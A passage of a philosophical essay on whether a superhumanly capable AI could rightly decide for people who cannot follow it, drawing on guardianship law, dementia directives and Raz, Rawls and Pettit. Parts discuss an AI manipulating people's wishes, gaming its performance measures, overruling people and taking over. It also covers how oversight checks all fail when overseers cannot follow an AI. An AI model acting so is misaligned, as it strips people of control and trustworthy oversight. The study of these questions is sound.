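Guardianship law limits and supervises guardians rather than relying on the choice of good ones. An English court that appoints a deputy is supposed to keep the deputy's powers as narrow and brief as it reasonably can. The deputy must act in the person's best interests, may not profit from the role, and may have to send reports to a public official. The court can also remove the deputy. A Massachusetts statute sets a time limit on some treatments that a court authorises by substituted judgment. The court must review each order at least once a year to see whether the patient's circumstances have changed so much that she would no longer consent if she were competent. The authority to treat her ends on the order's expiry date unless the court extends it.

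In 2026 British judges reconsidered whether people who seem content need this kind of protection. In its 2014 *Cheshire West* decision, the UK Supreme Court had held that a person who lacks capacity is deprived of her liberty if she is under continuous supervision and control and is not free to leave, even if she is happy with the arrangement. As Lady Hale put it, "a gilded cage is still a cage". The ruling entitled such people to have a judge or independent assessor check their placement. According to the New Law Journal, around 400,000 people a year in England and Wales came to count as deprived of their liberty. Solicitors Journal's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West in landmark deprivation of liberty ruling* reports that referrals in England rose from about 13,700 to 332,455 a year, with a backlog of more than 123,000.

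The UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled that decision in June 2026. It held in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) that someone who lacks the legal capacity to decide where she lives may still validly consent to being confined there. She needs only enough awareness of her situation to know and communicate whether she is happy with it. Lord Sales and Lady Simler gave dignity as one reason. In a passage quoted by Hall (2026), they wrote that whether someone experiences a place as detention or as a supportive home is "a basic aspect of human experience", and they saw no good reason to discount her own view of it.

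They also acknowledged that it can be hard to tell whether a disabled person is agreeing or merely putting up with something. Their reasoning, reproduced in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*, says that nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt. The three charities that had intervened in the case still called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. Davidson (2026), in *A gilded cage is no longer a cage*, says the more flexible approach could weaken safeguards for vulnerable adults.

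People in the Institutions case also find daily life pleasant and can say so. The 2026 ruling is persuasive about what their contentment can show, since nobody is better placed than Ana to know whether her town feels like a home or a prison. But someone happy in a care home may not know that the manager is overcharging her, and an inspector might find out. Ana's contentment is even weaker evidence that all is well if the AI can influence it. On this point the 2014 rule is the better model for AI, because it made independent checks available whether or not anyone complained.

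### If everyone is a ward

Much of guardianship law could apply to an AI. A court could authorise one to treat Ana's infections for a year, but not to do anything else to her body. The AI would have to act for Ana rather than the company that built it, consult her wherever she had a view, and report what it had done. Its authority would lapse unless a judge renewed it.

But guardians answer to people who can understand what they are doing. The judges in the cases of James, YD and EF did not need medical training, because doctors could explain the treatment and other doctors could contradict them. The trial judge in James's case gave no extra weight to an independent specialist who had first advised stopping all treatment on the ground that James would never work as a musician again. The judge could see that this was a bad reason. If an AI's reasons were incomprehensible, no expert witness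 could explain them and no judge could recognise a bad one.

A judge could still check whether patients recovered, whether the AI had exceeded its powers, and whether it had told people one thing and done another. She could also consult a second AI, but if the two disagreed about something no human could follow, she could not tell which was right. In the Medicine case these checks might well be enough. In the Institutions case, she could discover that the AI had broken a promise about Ana's garden, but not that it had chosen an unfair principle for distributing land.

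Guardianship law also measures incapacity against what ordinary adults can do. Under the English Act, a person who cannot follow a decision lacks capacity only if the cause is an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain. A healthy adult who cannot follow an AI has neither, so she keeps her right to decide. If the cause made no difference, each more capable AI could turn more healthy adults into wards, which is also the problem with Feinberg's exception for uninformed choices. That is a reason to consider the cause, though one could object that she understands no more than someone with a brain injury would. The UN committee's view also avoids the problem, because under it nobody loses the standing to decide, whatever she fails to understand.

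Neither rule makes people any better at deciding. They would keep the right to vote on the new order in the Institutions case without being able to judge it. Yet appointing the AI as their guardian would make things worse, because guardianship depends on people who are not wards. These people appoint the guardian, hear complaints, notice when an old man has stopped getting visitors, and change the law when it works badly. If nobody can follow what the AI does and everyone is its ward, that includes the judges, so no court could oversee it.

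People could set up the rules while they still understand the AI, as someone may write an advance directive before dementia sets in. In the Decline case, though, the judges who had to apply those rules would have declined along with everyone else. More hopefully, people might be wards only on the matters they could not follow. They would still know when they were in pain, whether the AI had kept its promises and whether it had listened to them, and a court of such people could remove the AI on any of those grounds. The court could not judge whether the AI was right about the rest. On those matters the AI would be ruling rather than acting as a guardian under a court, and it would need a right to rule.

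## Dementia and the conflict between earlier and present wishes

People who still understand an AI could leave it instructions for the time when they no longer do, but they might later want something else. Philosophers have argued about the same conflict in dementia for decades, usually by discussing a woman called Margo.

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no apparent order and did not seem to remember anyone's name. Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known, as Matilda Carter recounts in *Advance Directives* (2022). In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo, while she was well, had signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia. On Dworkin's view, if she then caught pneumonia that antibiotics would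 probably cure, her doctors should let her die, both for her own good and out of respect for her decision.

### What outlasts understanding

His argument about her good depends on distinguishing two kinds of interest. *Experiential interests* are interests in how life feels. *Critical interests* are interests in what makes a life a success by the person's own considered standards, such as raising children well or finishing a book. There is no point in giving a grown woman the dolls she loved at five if she would no longer enjoy them. But it can make sense to preserve a sailor's beautiful wooden boat for his sake even after he has died, to use an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

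Margo has plenty of experiential interests. Ronald Dworkin thought she could no longer consider her life as a whole, so she could not form a new view of her critical interests. Her earlier view therefore still applied. He compared the last stage of a life to the last scene of a play, which can spoil everything before it. Since he also thought critical interests matter more than experiential ones, he concluded that an early death would be better for Margo than years of contented dementia.

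That ranking is hard to accept without exceptions. Franklin-Hall (2024) points out in *Remaining True to Ourselves* that the smallest gain in someone's critical interests would not outweigh intense, prolonged pain. The argument also fits awkwardly with Ronald Dworkin's own endorsement constraint. Margo does not endorse dying now, so he has to rely on an endorsement she gave years ago and can no longer understand.

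### The authority of an earlier decision

Ronald Dworkin's separate argument about respect would apply even if death were bad for the person with dementia. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he asks why we let people make choices that are against their interests. The reason can't just be that people usually know their interests best, because we also let a patient refuse treatment she knows she needs so that someone else can have it. He thinks we allow such choices because autonomy lets people shape their lives by their own values.

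On Ronald Dworkin's view, a person has a right to autonomy as long as she has the general ability to direct her life by a reasonably coherent set of values. She doesn't lose that right by failing to understand a particular problem, so someone who can no longer manage a complicated business may still be in charge of her life. But if a patient's choices constantly contradict one another, or have no connection with her former character, she has lost that ability. The decisions she made while she had it keep their authority, a principle Dworkin calls *precedent autonomy*.

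Ronald Dworkin tests this on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If the man begs while in his right mind, Dworkin would give him the blood, even if the man is sure to be appalled the next day. If the man begs while temporarily deranged by an accident, and will be appalled once he recovers, Dworkin would withhold it. The man regrets the transfusion in both cases, so the difference must be that he was able to change his mind only in the first.

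This shows that future regret is not enough to justify ignoring someone's plea, but not that we could ignore the plea if no regret would follow. Margo will never recover or regret her antibiotics, so a closer comparison would be a Witness who stays deranged and happy for the rest of his life. Many people who would withhold blood from the first Witness would probably give it to this one.

Ronald Dworkin admits that his view has "austere consequences". It implies that if a patient signed a document years ago refusing life-saving treatment and now pleads for it, doctors violate her autonomy by saving her, though he allows that they may have other good reasons to do so. He also limits the principle to decisions the patient actually made about the situation she is now in, so relatives cannot invoke it by arguing that she was always independent and would have hated this.

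### Present capacities

Rebecca Dresser argued in 1986 that a patient's interests depend on what she is physically and mentally capable of now. Privacy and dignity matter to most competent people, but Dresser calls it "nonsense" to claim that they affect the well-being of many severely impaired patients (quoted in Franklin-Hall). Whoever decides for Margo can affect only her present and future, and Margo wants to go on painting. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Dresser concluded that carers should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy their lives.

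Dresser also doubts that healthy people are well placed to write such directives. Before her illness, Margo could not know how dementia would feel to her or what treatments would exist. Many people also take life one day at a time, without sharply separating their critical projects from what they enjoy. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), Dresser adds that society's duties to disabled people support limits on what a directive can control.

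More radically, dementia might change someone's psychology so much that the patient is no longer the person who signed the advance directive. Ronald Dworkin believes that a person survives even the most serious dementia, but accepts that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if this were false.

In *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, Hawkins (2014) reaches a similar view of the patient's good without assuming that she has become someone else. In her example, Rupina knew when she wrote her directive that some people with dementia are content, but she disliked the idea of her life ending that way. She is now happy and afraid of dying. Hawkins thinks antibiotics would be best for her, though she leaves open whether respect for Rupina's autonomy is a reason to withhold them. Hawkins compares past desires to those of Fariya, who once longed to publish her poems but now wants to be a literary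 critic. If published poets are not taken seriously as critics, a friend who publishes the old poems harms Fariya, and her former longing does nothing to offset the harm.

Fariya changed her own mind, however, and it is less clear that Rupina did. A lost concern also sometimes still seems to matter. If a scholar with dementia had forgotten his last book and someone destroyed the manuscript, most of us would think this harmed him. Franklin-Hall also describes Jay, who longs for his daughter's forgiveness. When she finally leaves a message forgiving him, he is so ill that it only annoys him, and he dies without recovering. On Hawkins's view, the forgiveness did him no good. Franklin-Hall replies that we should ask what Jay really thought about it, which may differ from how he felt in his last hours.

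### Valuing without a view of one's whole life

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska (1999) accepts much of Ronald Dworkin's framework but denies that patients like Margo have lost their critical interests or their capacity for autonomy. In her view, a person values something, rather than merely wanting it, if they think they are right to value it, their self-worth is tied to it, and it matters to them apart from any experience it gives them. A patient in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may, in this sense, value helping others without being able to think about their life as a whole.

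A patient with dementia who still has values may be too confused to act on them, but carers can help her do so. Jaworska therefore thinks others should treat the patient according to her present values, and go back to her earlier ones only when she can no longer value anything. In later work, Jaworska lowered the threshold further, to the ability to care about things in a sustained way.

We can't tell from Firlik's description whether Margo values painting or just finds it pleasant. The larger problem is that a single threshold determines whether earlier wishes count. Franklin-Hall gives the example of Ms. Bell, who always wanted her heirlooms to stay in the family but, because of dementia, no longer cares about this and happily gives them to neighbours. Her old wish would not count at 85 if she still cared about other people, but it would count again at 88 if she no longer cared about anything.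 It would be strange if keeping the heirlooms in the family stopped being good for her for three years and then became good again because she had stopped caring about her neighbours.

### Who changed her mind?

Franklin-Hall avoids the threshold by considering each value separately. Normally a person's present values replace her earlier ones because she has revised them. She need not have thought much about the change, but she must be *answerable* for it, meaning that it would make sense to ask her why she changed her mind. She is answerable only if she can still understand and appreciate why she used to hold the value.

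Don once wanted to stay a bachelor and now loves being a husband and father. His old outlook feels alien to him, but he can see its appeal, so it no longer counts. Mr. O'Connor was a devout man who thought refusing lifesaving treatment was wrong. Alzheimer's has destroyed his grasp of those beliefs, and he now says he is ready to die. The philosopher Dennis McKerlie wrote of a similar patient that she "did not change her mind, the disease changed her mind". Mr. O'Connor still has an interest in living by his faith, which Franklin-Hall calls an *enduring interest*, but his present wishes count too.

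Some earlier values do not last. A woman who loved the city only for how it made her feel has no interest in living there once the noise frightens her. We should also discount values that rested on false predictions. If Margo refused treatment because she wrongly expected dementia to be miserable, her directive has little force. It has more if she had Rupina's reasons.

When old and new values conflict, Franklin-Hall suggests imagining the person as she was just before her illness. This earlier self watches her present self with sympathy and says what she would want if she were about to take that self's place. The test is similar to Railton's test with Lonnie but harder to apply. A healthy Ms. Bell might relent when she saw how much joy the gifts gave her, or she might be horrified, and her relatives could honestly disagree about which. Franklin-Hall concedes that the method may favour the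 earlier outlook, since the earlier self does the judging. He is also explaining only what is good for people like Ms. Bell, not claiming that others may always enforce it.

Matilda Carter thinks the present self's judgment should decide. In her view, carers should always follow a patient's *authentic* preferences, which are those the patient would not deeply repudiate if she reflected on them. Margo cannot reflect in this way, so others must do it for her, using what they know of her settled character as it is now. Since Margo is happy every day, she would probably repudiate the directive.

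Carter's method is most useful when someone gave several reasons for refusing treatment. Suppose Margo refused resuscitation because she did not want to live with dementia, and because the procedure often breaks ribs and rarely works on frail patients. Her happiness undermines the first reason, but she may dislike pain as much as ever, so doctors should still not resuscitate her.

The method is less convincing about Margo's life as a whole. If she became able to reflect, she might start worrying again about how her life would end. Carter replies that this is irrelevant because Margo will never have that ability. But Carter's own test depends on what Margo would think if she had it. If we imagine her with enough insight to reject the directive, it is hard to see why we shouldn't also imagine her remembering why she signed it.

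### The Dutch case

In April 2016 a doctor at a nursing home in The Hague ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with Alzheimer's. The woman had written two directives while her doctors considered her competent. According to the Regional Euthanasia Review Committees' *Decisionally incompetent patient without a clear advance directive*, she wrote in the first that she wanted euthanasia when she could no longer live at home with her husband but was still competent to some degree. In the second, written a year before her death, she said she wanted it "when I myself think the time is ripe". She had seen her mother go through dementia in an institution and did not want the same for herself.

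As she got worse she often said that she wanted to die, and soon began adding, "But not now." When her family doctor explained euthanasia to her, she thought it went too far. He mentioned the nursing home, and she answered, "All right, maybe then." She moved there seven weeks before her death. By then, according to the doctor who later ended her life, she no longer understood the words "euthanasia" and "dementia". She was often desperate and restless, and two independent doctors supported going ahead. But she also said several times that it was not that bad yet.

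The doctor put a sedative in the woman's coffee without telling her, because she would probably have refused it. Later, she sat up as the doctor injected the lethal drugs, and her family held her while the doctor finished.

The review committee found against the doctor. It reasoned that the woman seemed to have assumed she would ask for euthanasia herself when the time came, and that the doctor should have chosen the more cautious reading because death is irreversible. The committee also objected to the hidden sedative, because the woman might have been able to decide that she did not want a needle in her arm even if she could not understand what it was for.

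Prosecutors then charged the doctor. According to Asscher and van de Vathorst, she was the first to face trial since the Dutch euthanasia act of 2002. A district court acquitted her of murder in September 2019. A disciplinary tribunal gave her a warning.

In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court (2020) held that a doctor may follow a written request for euthanasia from a patient whose advanced dementia prevents her from expressing her will. The request must specifically cover that situation, and the patient must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. Doctors may interpret the request using other evidence of what she intended, but they may not follow it if her words or behaviour show that her condition is not the one she had in mind. The court also accepted that unpredictable behaviour can be a reason to sedate a patient beforehand. It upheld the district court's reasoning and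 set aside the warning, although the ruling had no legal effect on the parties, according to the Dutch Supreme Court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020). DutchNews.nl's *More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients* (2020) reports that the review committees relaxed their guidance later that year.

The court did not endorse Ronald Dworkin's view of Margo. Margo is not suffering, so under this ruling her directive could not justify euthanasia, though refusing antibiotics is different from asking for a lethal injection. The case also involved less conflict between past and present wishes than it first appears to. The woman had wanted to judge for herself when the time was ripe, and whenever anyone asked, she said it wasn't. The committee's reading seems closer to what she wrote. The doctor's best defence was that if the woman could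 no longer make that judgment, waiting for it would have left her in the place she had most wanted to avoid.

### When a society forgets why

Suppose the people in the Decline case once told their AI to keep a tenth of their farmland wild, because wild plants carry genes that might save the crops from a future disease. They can no longer follow that reasoning and now want to plant orchards on that land.

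Ronald Dworkin is the strictest of these writers about holding Margo to her earlier wishes, but his theory favours the orchards. These people have lost their understanding of one subject but still direct their own lives, so they keep their right to autonomy and can overrule their earlier decision. That decision would bind them only if they could no longer direct their lives at all. Jaworska's theory supports the orchards even more easily, because it requires only that people still value things. Dresser would consider what they can care about now, which presumably includes having enough to eat, so the wild land might still be good for them as a means to that.

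Franklin-Hall's account gives the old aim the most weight. If people can follow the argument about genes when the AI reminds them of it, and still prefer orchards, they have changed their minds. If they can no longer understand the argument, they never gave up the aim, and they may have an enduring interest in it alongside their interest in orchards. He developed the account for people with impairments such as dementia, so applying it to healthy adults who have fallen out of practice is a stretch. Many of them could probably relearn the argument, and would then be answerable for rejecting it.

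Unlike a disease, an AI can benefit from the changes it causes in people. If it serves only their present wishes, it can be rewarded for manipulating them, as in the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories. But if old instructions become binding once people stop understanding them, an AI built to pursue the old aims does better when people forget. Matilda Carter's test does not help much here, because an AI could make people's new character perfectly settled.

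The AI should therefore follow an earlier instruction if the AI itself caused people to change their minds. It should also do so during a temporary lapse, like the Witness's delirium, if people will soon be able to decide again. Otherwise, people who still run their own lives should usually be able to overrule their earlier decisions, even if they are making a mistake. The AI can tell them that it expects a famine, which they understand, and it can leave the wild land until last, since nobody can bring back an extinct plant. If the old aim doesn't require them to give up anything they now care about, the AI should keep pursuing it.

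Even within one lifetime, a society's instruction is weaker than a personal directive. Margo signed her own directive, but if Bea voted against the wild land and lost, the instruction was never her decision, so precedent autonomy gives it no authority over her. She may still have had a duty to obey the vote, but that duty would depend on the vote's authority.

### When the people change too

If the decline takes generations, the arguments for earlier wishes are much weaker. Ronald Dworkin says that a healthy person's control over her later, demented self counts as autonomy rather than paternalism only because they are the same person, and ancestors and descendants are different people. Franklin-Hall's account does not apply either, because it concerns values that a person once held and has not revised, and the descendants never held them.

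Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock suggest that if dementia replaced a person with a new individual who was not a person, the earlier individual would have something like a property right over the later one. But they hold that if the successor is a person, such control would violate her rights. People who cannot understand an AI are still persons, so this property right would not extend to them.

The ancestors may have interests in what happens after their deaths, but these are probably weak. Hawkins imagines a charity worker who must spend a sum of money on one of two strangers, who would benefit equally. If one of them is dead, and the money would go towards fulfilling his wishes, it seems preposterous to think his claim is as strong as the living stranger's. We honour wills, but they cover only a few matters, such as property, the body and the care of dependents. An instruction about how everyone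 must live for centuries goes far beyond what a will covers.

The instruction has no clear expiry date. If one person in fifty dies each year at random and a newborn replaces them, then after 35 years about half the population will have had no part in giving the instruction. Only the survivors could still claim an enduring interest in the wild land. The AI would have to weigh the two groups' interests against each other, so the problem would change from staying true to one's earlier self to being fair between people.

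The ancestors' instructions can still matter as evidence. They understood why the wild plants were important, and if they were right, a crop disease will starve their descendants regardless of how anyone voted. The living cannot check the AI's reasoning that the old rule has become unnecessary. The ancestors could check the reasoning of the AI of their own day, and their instructions may be the last judgment on the subject by a human who understood it. The living therefore have good reason to hesitate before they let the AI plough up the land, but the decision is still theirs.

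## By what right a helper may decide for people who cannot follow it

If the decision about the wild land belongs to the living, an AI that kept the land wild against their wishes would need a right to overrule them. Philosophers call the right to decide for others *legitimacy*, and distinguish it from the ability to decide well. A vet who cures a dog against its owner's instructions has the ability but not the right. But the legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought the ability to guide people well can sometimes create a right to direct them, even if they don't understand the reasons.

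### Authority as a service

Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), asked what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the *service conception*, is that authorities are legitimate when they help people do what those people already have reason to do. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

- Following the authority's directives must make a person better at acting on the reasons that apply to her than she would be by following her own judgment. Raz called this the normal justification thesis.
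- On the matter in question, getting it right must be more important than deciding for oneself (the independence condition).
- The authority must base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs (the dependence thesis).

Suppose Bea decides each day whether to water her trees. She is right on 80 days out of 100, the AI is right on 95, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 23 days, and the AI will be right on 19 of them. If Bea always follows the AI, she will make the right decision on 15 more days than she would alone. If she overrules it whenever she feels confident, she will probably lose some of that gain, unless she can pick out the four days on which she is right and it is wrong. This is why Raz thinks a legitimate directive should replace a person's own weighing of the reasons, rather than count as one more reason to weigh. He compares it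 to a court's judgment, which the parties can't reopen once the judge has heard their arguments.

The independence condition protects choices such as whom to marry. Raz thinks people partly create what is valuable in their lives by choosing their own projects and relationships. So even if an AI could find Ana a better husband than she could, it would have no authority to choose one for her. Someone who thinks a people should also write its own laws could extend the condition to whole societies, which would put much of the new order in the Institutions case outside the AI's authority.

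Raz's theory also gives the same authority more power over some people than others. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he suggested that an expert pharmacologist may not be bound by the government's judgment about which drugs are safe, although other people are. An AI that knew more than every pharmacologist could have authority over all of them.

### How people could know

None of the three conditions requires people to understand the authority's reasons. But Raz added that people must be able to find out, by reasonable inquiry, whether the authority meets them. Otherwise they would obey the right authority only by luck. Bea can do this by counting healthy trees, and people in the Medicine case can do it by seeing who recovers.

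Kirby points out that Raz did not always insist on this. Elsewhere Raz held that a government founded on sound principles has authority even over Nazis and religious extremists who will never accept those principles. He tried to reconcile the two positions by saying that people of normal capacities can "in principle" see that a sound principle is justified, if necessary by relying on what others tell them. Kirby doubts that this means much. If John Rawls had studied Robert Nozick's libertarianism at length and still rejected it, we could say that he would have accepted it if he had held different beliefs, but we could also say that Kirby's dog would accept libertarianism if the dog were a libertarian philosopher.

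Kirby concludes that Raz has to choose whether people must be able to recognise an authority as legitimate. If they must, obeying it is consistent with relying on their own judgment, but a government has no authority over those who sincerely reject its principles. If not, the government can have authority over those people too, whatever they think of it.

In the Institutions case, whether the AI has any right to rule depends on whether legitimacy has to be knowable. An extremist can at least hear the justification from someone who understands it, but nobody understands why the new order is fair, so people would have to take the AI's word for it. If legitimacy has to be knowable, the AI's authority doesn't extend to the parts of the order that nobody can judge. Otherwise, the AI may have a right to rule that nobody can distinguish from a false claim to one.

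Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, argues that people may be unable to compare the value of better decisions with the value of deciding for themselves. If Ana can't say which matters more in choosing her work, she can't tell whether the independence condition is met, even if the AI has a good track record.

Rost considers Raz's theory the most promising route to legitimate AI government, but sees two problems with judging a very capable AI by its record. The first is that the AI may change society so much that nobody can work out what would have happened without it. Bea can manage one row of trees by her own judgment and compare the results, but a society has no unreformed copy of itself for comparison. The second is that the AI may foresee how people will measure its performance and influence the measurements.

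In *Authority and Expertise*, Daniel Viehoff argues that following a human expert is useful only if it is easier to identify what the expert requires than to assess the reasons oneself. In a diverse society, people often have grounds to trust different experts, so no single expert gains authority over everyone. Medicine may be an exception, because it is much easier to see which system cures people than to learn pharmacology. But finding out which of two AI systems has the right idea of fairness may be as hard as working out what is fair.

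### "What makes you boss?"

A ruler may lack the right to rule even when people know that the ruler's decisions are correct. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy and Razian Authority* that Raz's test misses what makes a democratic government legitimate, since a rational, expert dictator could pass it. Raz could reply that the independence condition excludes some dictators, but only where deciding for oneself matters more than deciding well. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, similarly argues that good outcomes cannot fully explain why democratic decisions have authority.

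David Estlund's objection is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about which are better. But he thinks inferring that those people should rule is a mistake, which he calls the *expert/boss fallacy*. Something else has to connect expertise with authority, and for Estlund that connection must be acceptable to all reasonable citizens. He argued in Cato Unbound (2006) that economists should not get extra votes for knowing best if some of these citizens could reasonably doubt that they do.

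Estlund doesn't think every boss is illegitimate, as he explains in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006). But majorities also boss people around, and *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) replies that "because I know best" is a better reason than "because there are more of us". Estlund answers that equal votes do not require anyone to accept that someone else is wiser, so a reasonable person has less to reject.

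Jason Brennan replies, in an article quoted in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, that one can oppose universal suffrage without committing the fallacy. He claims that incompetent people have no right to rule others, not that knowing more gives anyone a right to rule. If that is correct, human voters might have no right to impose their views about the new order on one another, since none of them can judge it. But that would leave no one with the right to impose a view, rather than giving that right to the AI.

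Estlund's basic requirement is that people could reasonably accept the authority, which doesn't always require understanding its reasoning. In the Medicine case, an excellent record might leave no reasonable doubt that the AI knows how to cure people. Even then, people would have to accept that its expertise gives it authority over them, rather than just giving them a reason to listen to it. In the Institutions case, people have no such record, so they can reasonably doubt the expertise itself.

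### Reasons, equality and control

Rawls gives understanding a more basic role. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that citizens should exercise political power under a constitution whose essentials they could all reasonably be expected to endorse as free and equal people. On basic questions of justice, they owe one another *public reasons*, which draw on shared political values, common sense and uncontroversial science. Most citizens can't follow the science, so an AI's forecast of a crop disease might count as a public reason if people came to trust such forecasts as they trust eclipse predictions.

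For Rawls, a principle for distributing land that no human could grasp would not justify the distribution, even if the principle were correct. Rulers might make mistakes, but even when their decisions are just, a government that can't give citizens reasons they could accept fails to treat them as free and equal. Rawls did not require a public justification for every decision, and citizens could have understandable reasons for letting an AI set water quotas. They could not justify the Institutions case in the same way, because property and the courts are among the basic matters on which people most need reasons they can share.

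The philosopher Thomas Christiano bases democracy on *public equality*, which means treating people as equals in a way they can see. Equal votes do this, because anyone can check that each person has one. If an AI gave everyone's interests the same weight by a method nobody could follow, people would be treated equally but couldn't tell whether the AI was favouring someone.

Christiano argues that people tend to understand their own interests better than other people's and to confuse what is fair with what suits them, so a visible form of equality protects everyone from rulers who sincerely but wrongly believe they are impartial. An unbiased AI would not need this safeguard. But Christiano also thinks people have an interest in seeing that their society recognises them as equals, which secret impartiality would not satisfy. An equal vote on whether to keep the AI would partly satisfy it,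 even if nobody could judge every policy.

Philip Pettit defines freedom as *non-domination*, which means not being subject to a power that could interfere at will. A slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never gives an order, because the slave still depends on the master staying kind. Bales applies this idea to AI in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. If AI systems controlled armies and economies and could ignore people's interests, they would plausibly dominate people even if they never used that power.

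Suppose Bea can follow every step of an AI's reasoning but can't stop it, while Ana can follow none of it but can join her neighbours in switching it off without suffering for it. On Pettit's view, the AI dominates Bea but might not dominate Ana. Understanding is therefore less basic than control. But Ana's control is of little use unless she understands enough to tell when the AI is acting against her and her neighbours' interests.

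Making the AI kinder wouldn't solve Pettit's problem. Bales notes that AI systems might build institutions that limit their own power over humans. This could help only if the systems couldn't dismantle those institutions, because otherwise people would still depend on the systems' goodwill.

### Guardians, despots and trustees

The idea that some people should rule others who can't judge their own good is much older than AI. In the *Republic*, Plato compared a city to a ship whose crew fight over the helm although none has studied navigation. They dismiss the one true navigator as a useless stargazer. Plato wanted philosophers to rule because he thought they knew what was good for the city. He denied the city's guardians private property to keep them from exploiting everyone else. But he also let rulers tell useful lies, including a myth that people are born with different metals in their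 souls. He wanted citizens to accept their place without having to understand the real reasons for it.

Estlund concedes that if some people know what a society ought to do, their knowledge seems to be a strong reason to give them the power to do it, though other moral considerations may outweigh that reason.

In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that a person's own good does not justify interfering with him, but he made an exception for people he called "barbarians". He thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern them, provided it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. In his view, they would be ready for liberty once free and equal discussion could improve them. Mill had worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which governed much of India.

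After the First World War, the League of Nations gave similar reasoning a legal form. Article 22 of its Covenant entrusted former German and Ottoman territories to "advanced nations", on the ground that the inhabitants were "not yet able to stand by themselves". The governing states had to send annual reports to a commission in Geneva. Inhabitants could petition the League, but only through the government they were complaining about.

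Iraq became independent in 1932. South Africa governed what is now Namibia until 1990, although the United Nations General Assembly had ended its mandate to do so in 1966. The Assembly had already rejected the reasoning behind the mandate system in 1960, when it declared that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparedness should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence.

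The people under these governments understood what it meant to lose their land or do forced labour. Their rulers' claim that they couldn't judge their own good was false, and it served the rulers' interests. This history is a strong reason to distrust anyone who makes such a claim while hoping to rule. It is weaker evidence about the Institutions case, where the claim is partly true, though people there would still know if they had lost their homes.

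Mill's exception wouldn't cover the Institutions case anyway. He defended despotism as a preparation for self-government, and an AI whose reasoning no human could ever follow wouldn't prepare anyone to take over from it. The mandates also show the danger of letting the ruler decide when its subjects are ready, since South Africa had strong reasons to keep finding that they weren't.

### Dahl's objections to a guardian who really is wiser

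In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl examined *guardianship*, rule by a minority with superior knowledge and virtue. Such rulers would need to know what is good for people, want to pursue it, and know how to achieve it. Dahl thought no identifiable group had shown it could meet this standard. We assume in all four cases that the AI meets it, so this objection does not apply.

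Choosing guardians is still difficult, because the people in the cases have no guarantee that the AI is what it seems. Power might not corrupt an AI as it corrupts humans, but these people would also need some way to know that.

Dahl also argued that technical knowledge cannot settle political questions, because these involve weighing risks and conflicting goals. An AI might know more about goals as well as means. But *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (Tasioulas 2022) argues that values are often incommensurable, so several options may be reasonable and none best. If a town can have either more farmland or more forest, and neither is better overall, greater wisdom will not reveal a right answer. People then have a good reason to choose for themselves, since doing so makes the decision no less accurate. This part of Dahl's objection holds as long as the AI can explain the options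 well enough for people to choose between them.

Dahl's objection to the comparison with doctors also survives. He pointed out that a patient who leaves a decision to her doctor still has the final say and can change doctors. Guardians want people to hand over the final say as well. People could delegate a great deal to a wiser AI and still keep the final say.

Finally, Dahl thought that people develop as moral agents by governing themselves, which a perfect guardian would prevent. This objection also still holds, but the loss of self-government it describes is a harm that saving enough lives could outweigh. Tasioulas adds that taking part in democratic decisions affirms people's standing as free and equal members of their community, whether or not the decisions are better as a result.

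### When one gap disables every check

Democracies already give a lot of power to experts whom few voters understand. Rost's main example is an independent central bank, whose economists set interest rates without asking voters. Following the political scientist Mark Bovens, he divides accountability into three parts. The bank publishes minutes (transparency), its officials justify their decisions to the legislature (answerability), and politicians can replace its leaders (sanctions). If the minutes reveal little, legislators can still question the governor, and if the answers are bad, they can appoint someone else.

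These checks catch far more mistakes if they are independent. Suppose each one misses 20% of serious mistakes. If they miss them for unrelated reasons, only 0.8% will get past all three. If they all miss the same mistakes because nobody can follow the reasoning, 20% will get past, and the second and third checks will have added nothing.

Rost argues that something like this would happen with an AI far more capable than its overseers. Published reasoning would be useless to people who couldn't follow it. Legislators couldn't judge the AI's answers to their questions, and they wouldn't know when to punish it or whether a punishment had worked. He finds that larger requirements would also fail together. Public justification, accountability and non-domination usually fail separately, but all three depend on people's ability to evaluate whoever governs them. Other requirements would fail for other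 reasons. For example, a single AI in charge would create a single point of failure whether or not anyone understood it.

The central bank example also suggests a limit to this argument. Much of the bank's accountability comes from an inflation target. Voters don't need economics to see that prices have risen by 9% when the target was 2%, and they could hold an AI to the same target. Rost accepts that AI authority might be workable where people can assess the outcomes. But voters couldn't judge from prices alone whether 2% was the right target, or whether the AI had met it by doing damage elsewhere.

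One could also object that Rost's result is built into his method, since he takes his standards from theories designed for humans governing other humans. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results by the same standards, so not everything fails them. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that the standards are right for an AI. Someone who cares only about outcomes will still reject some of the standards.

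### Advice that a judge cannot judge

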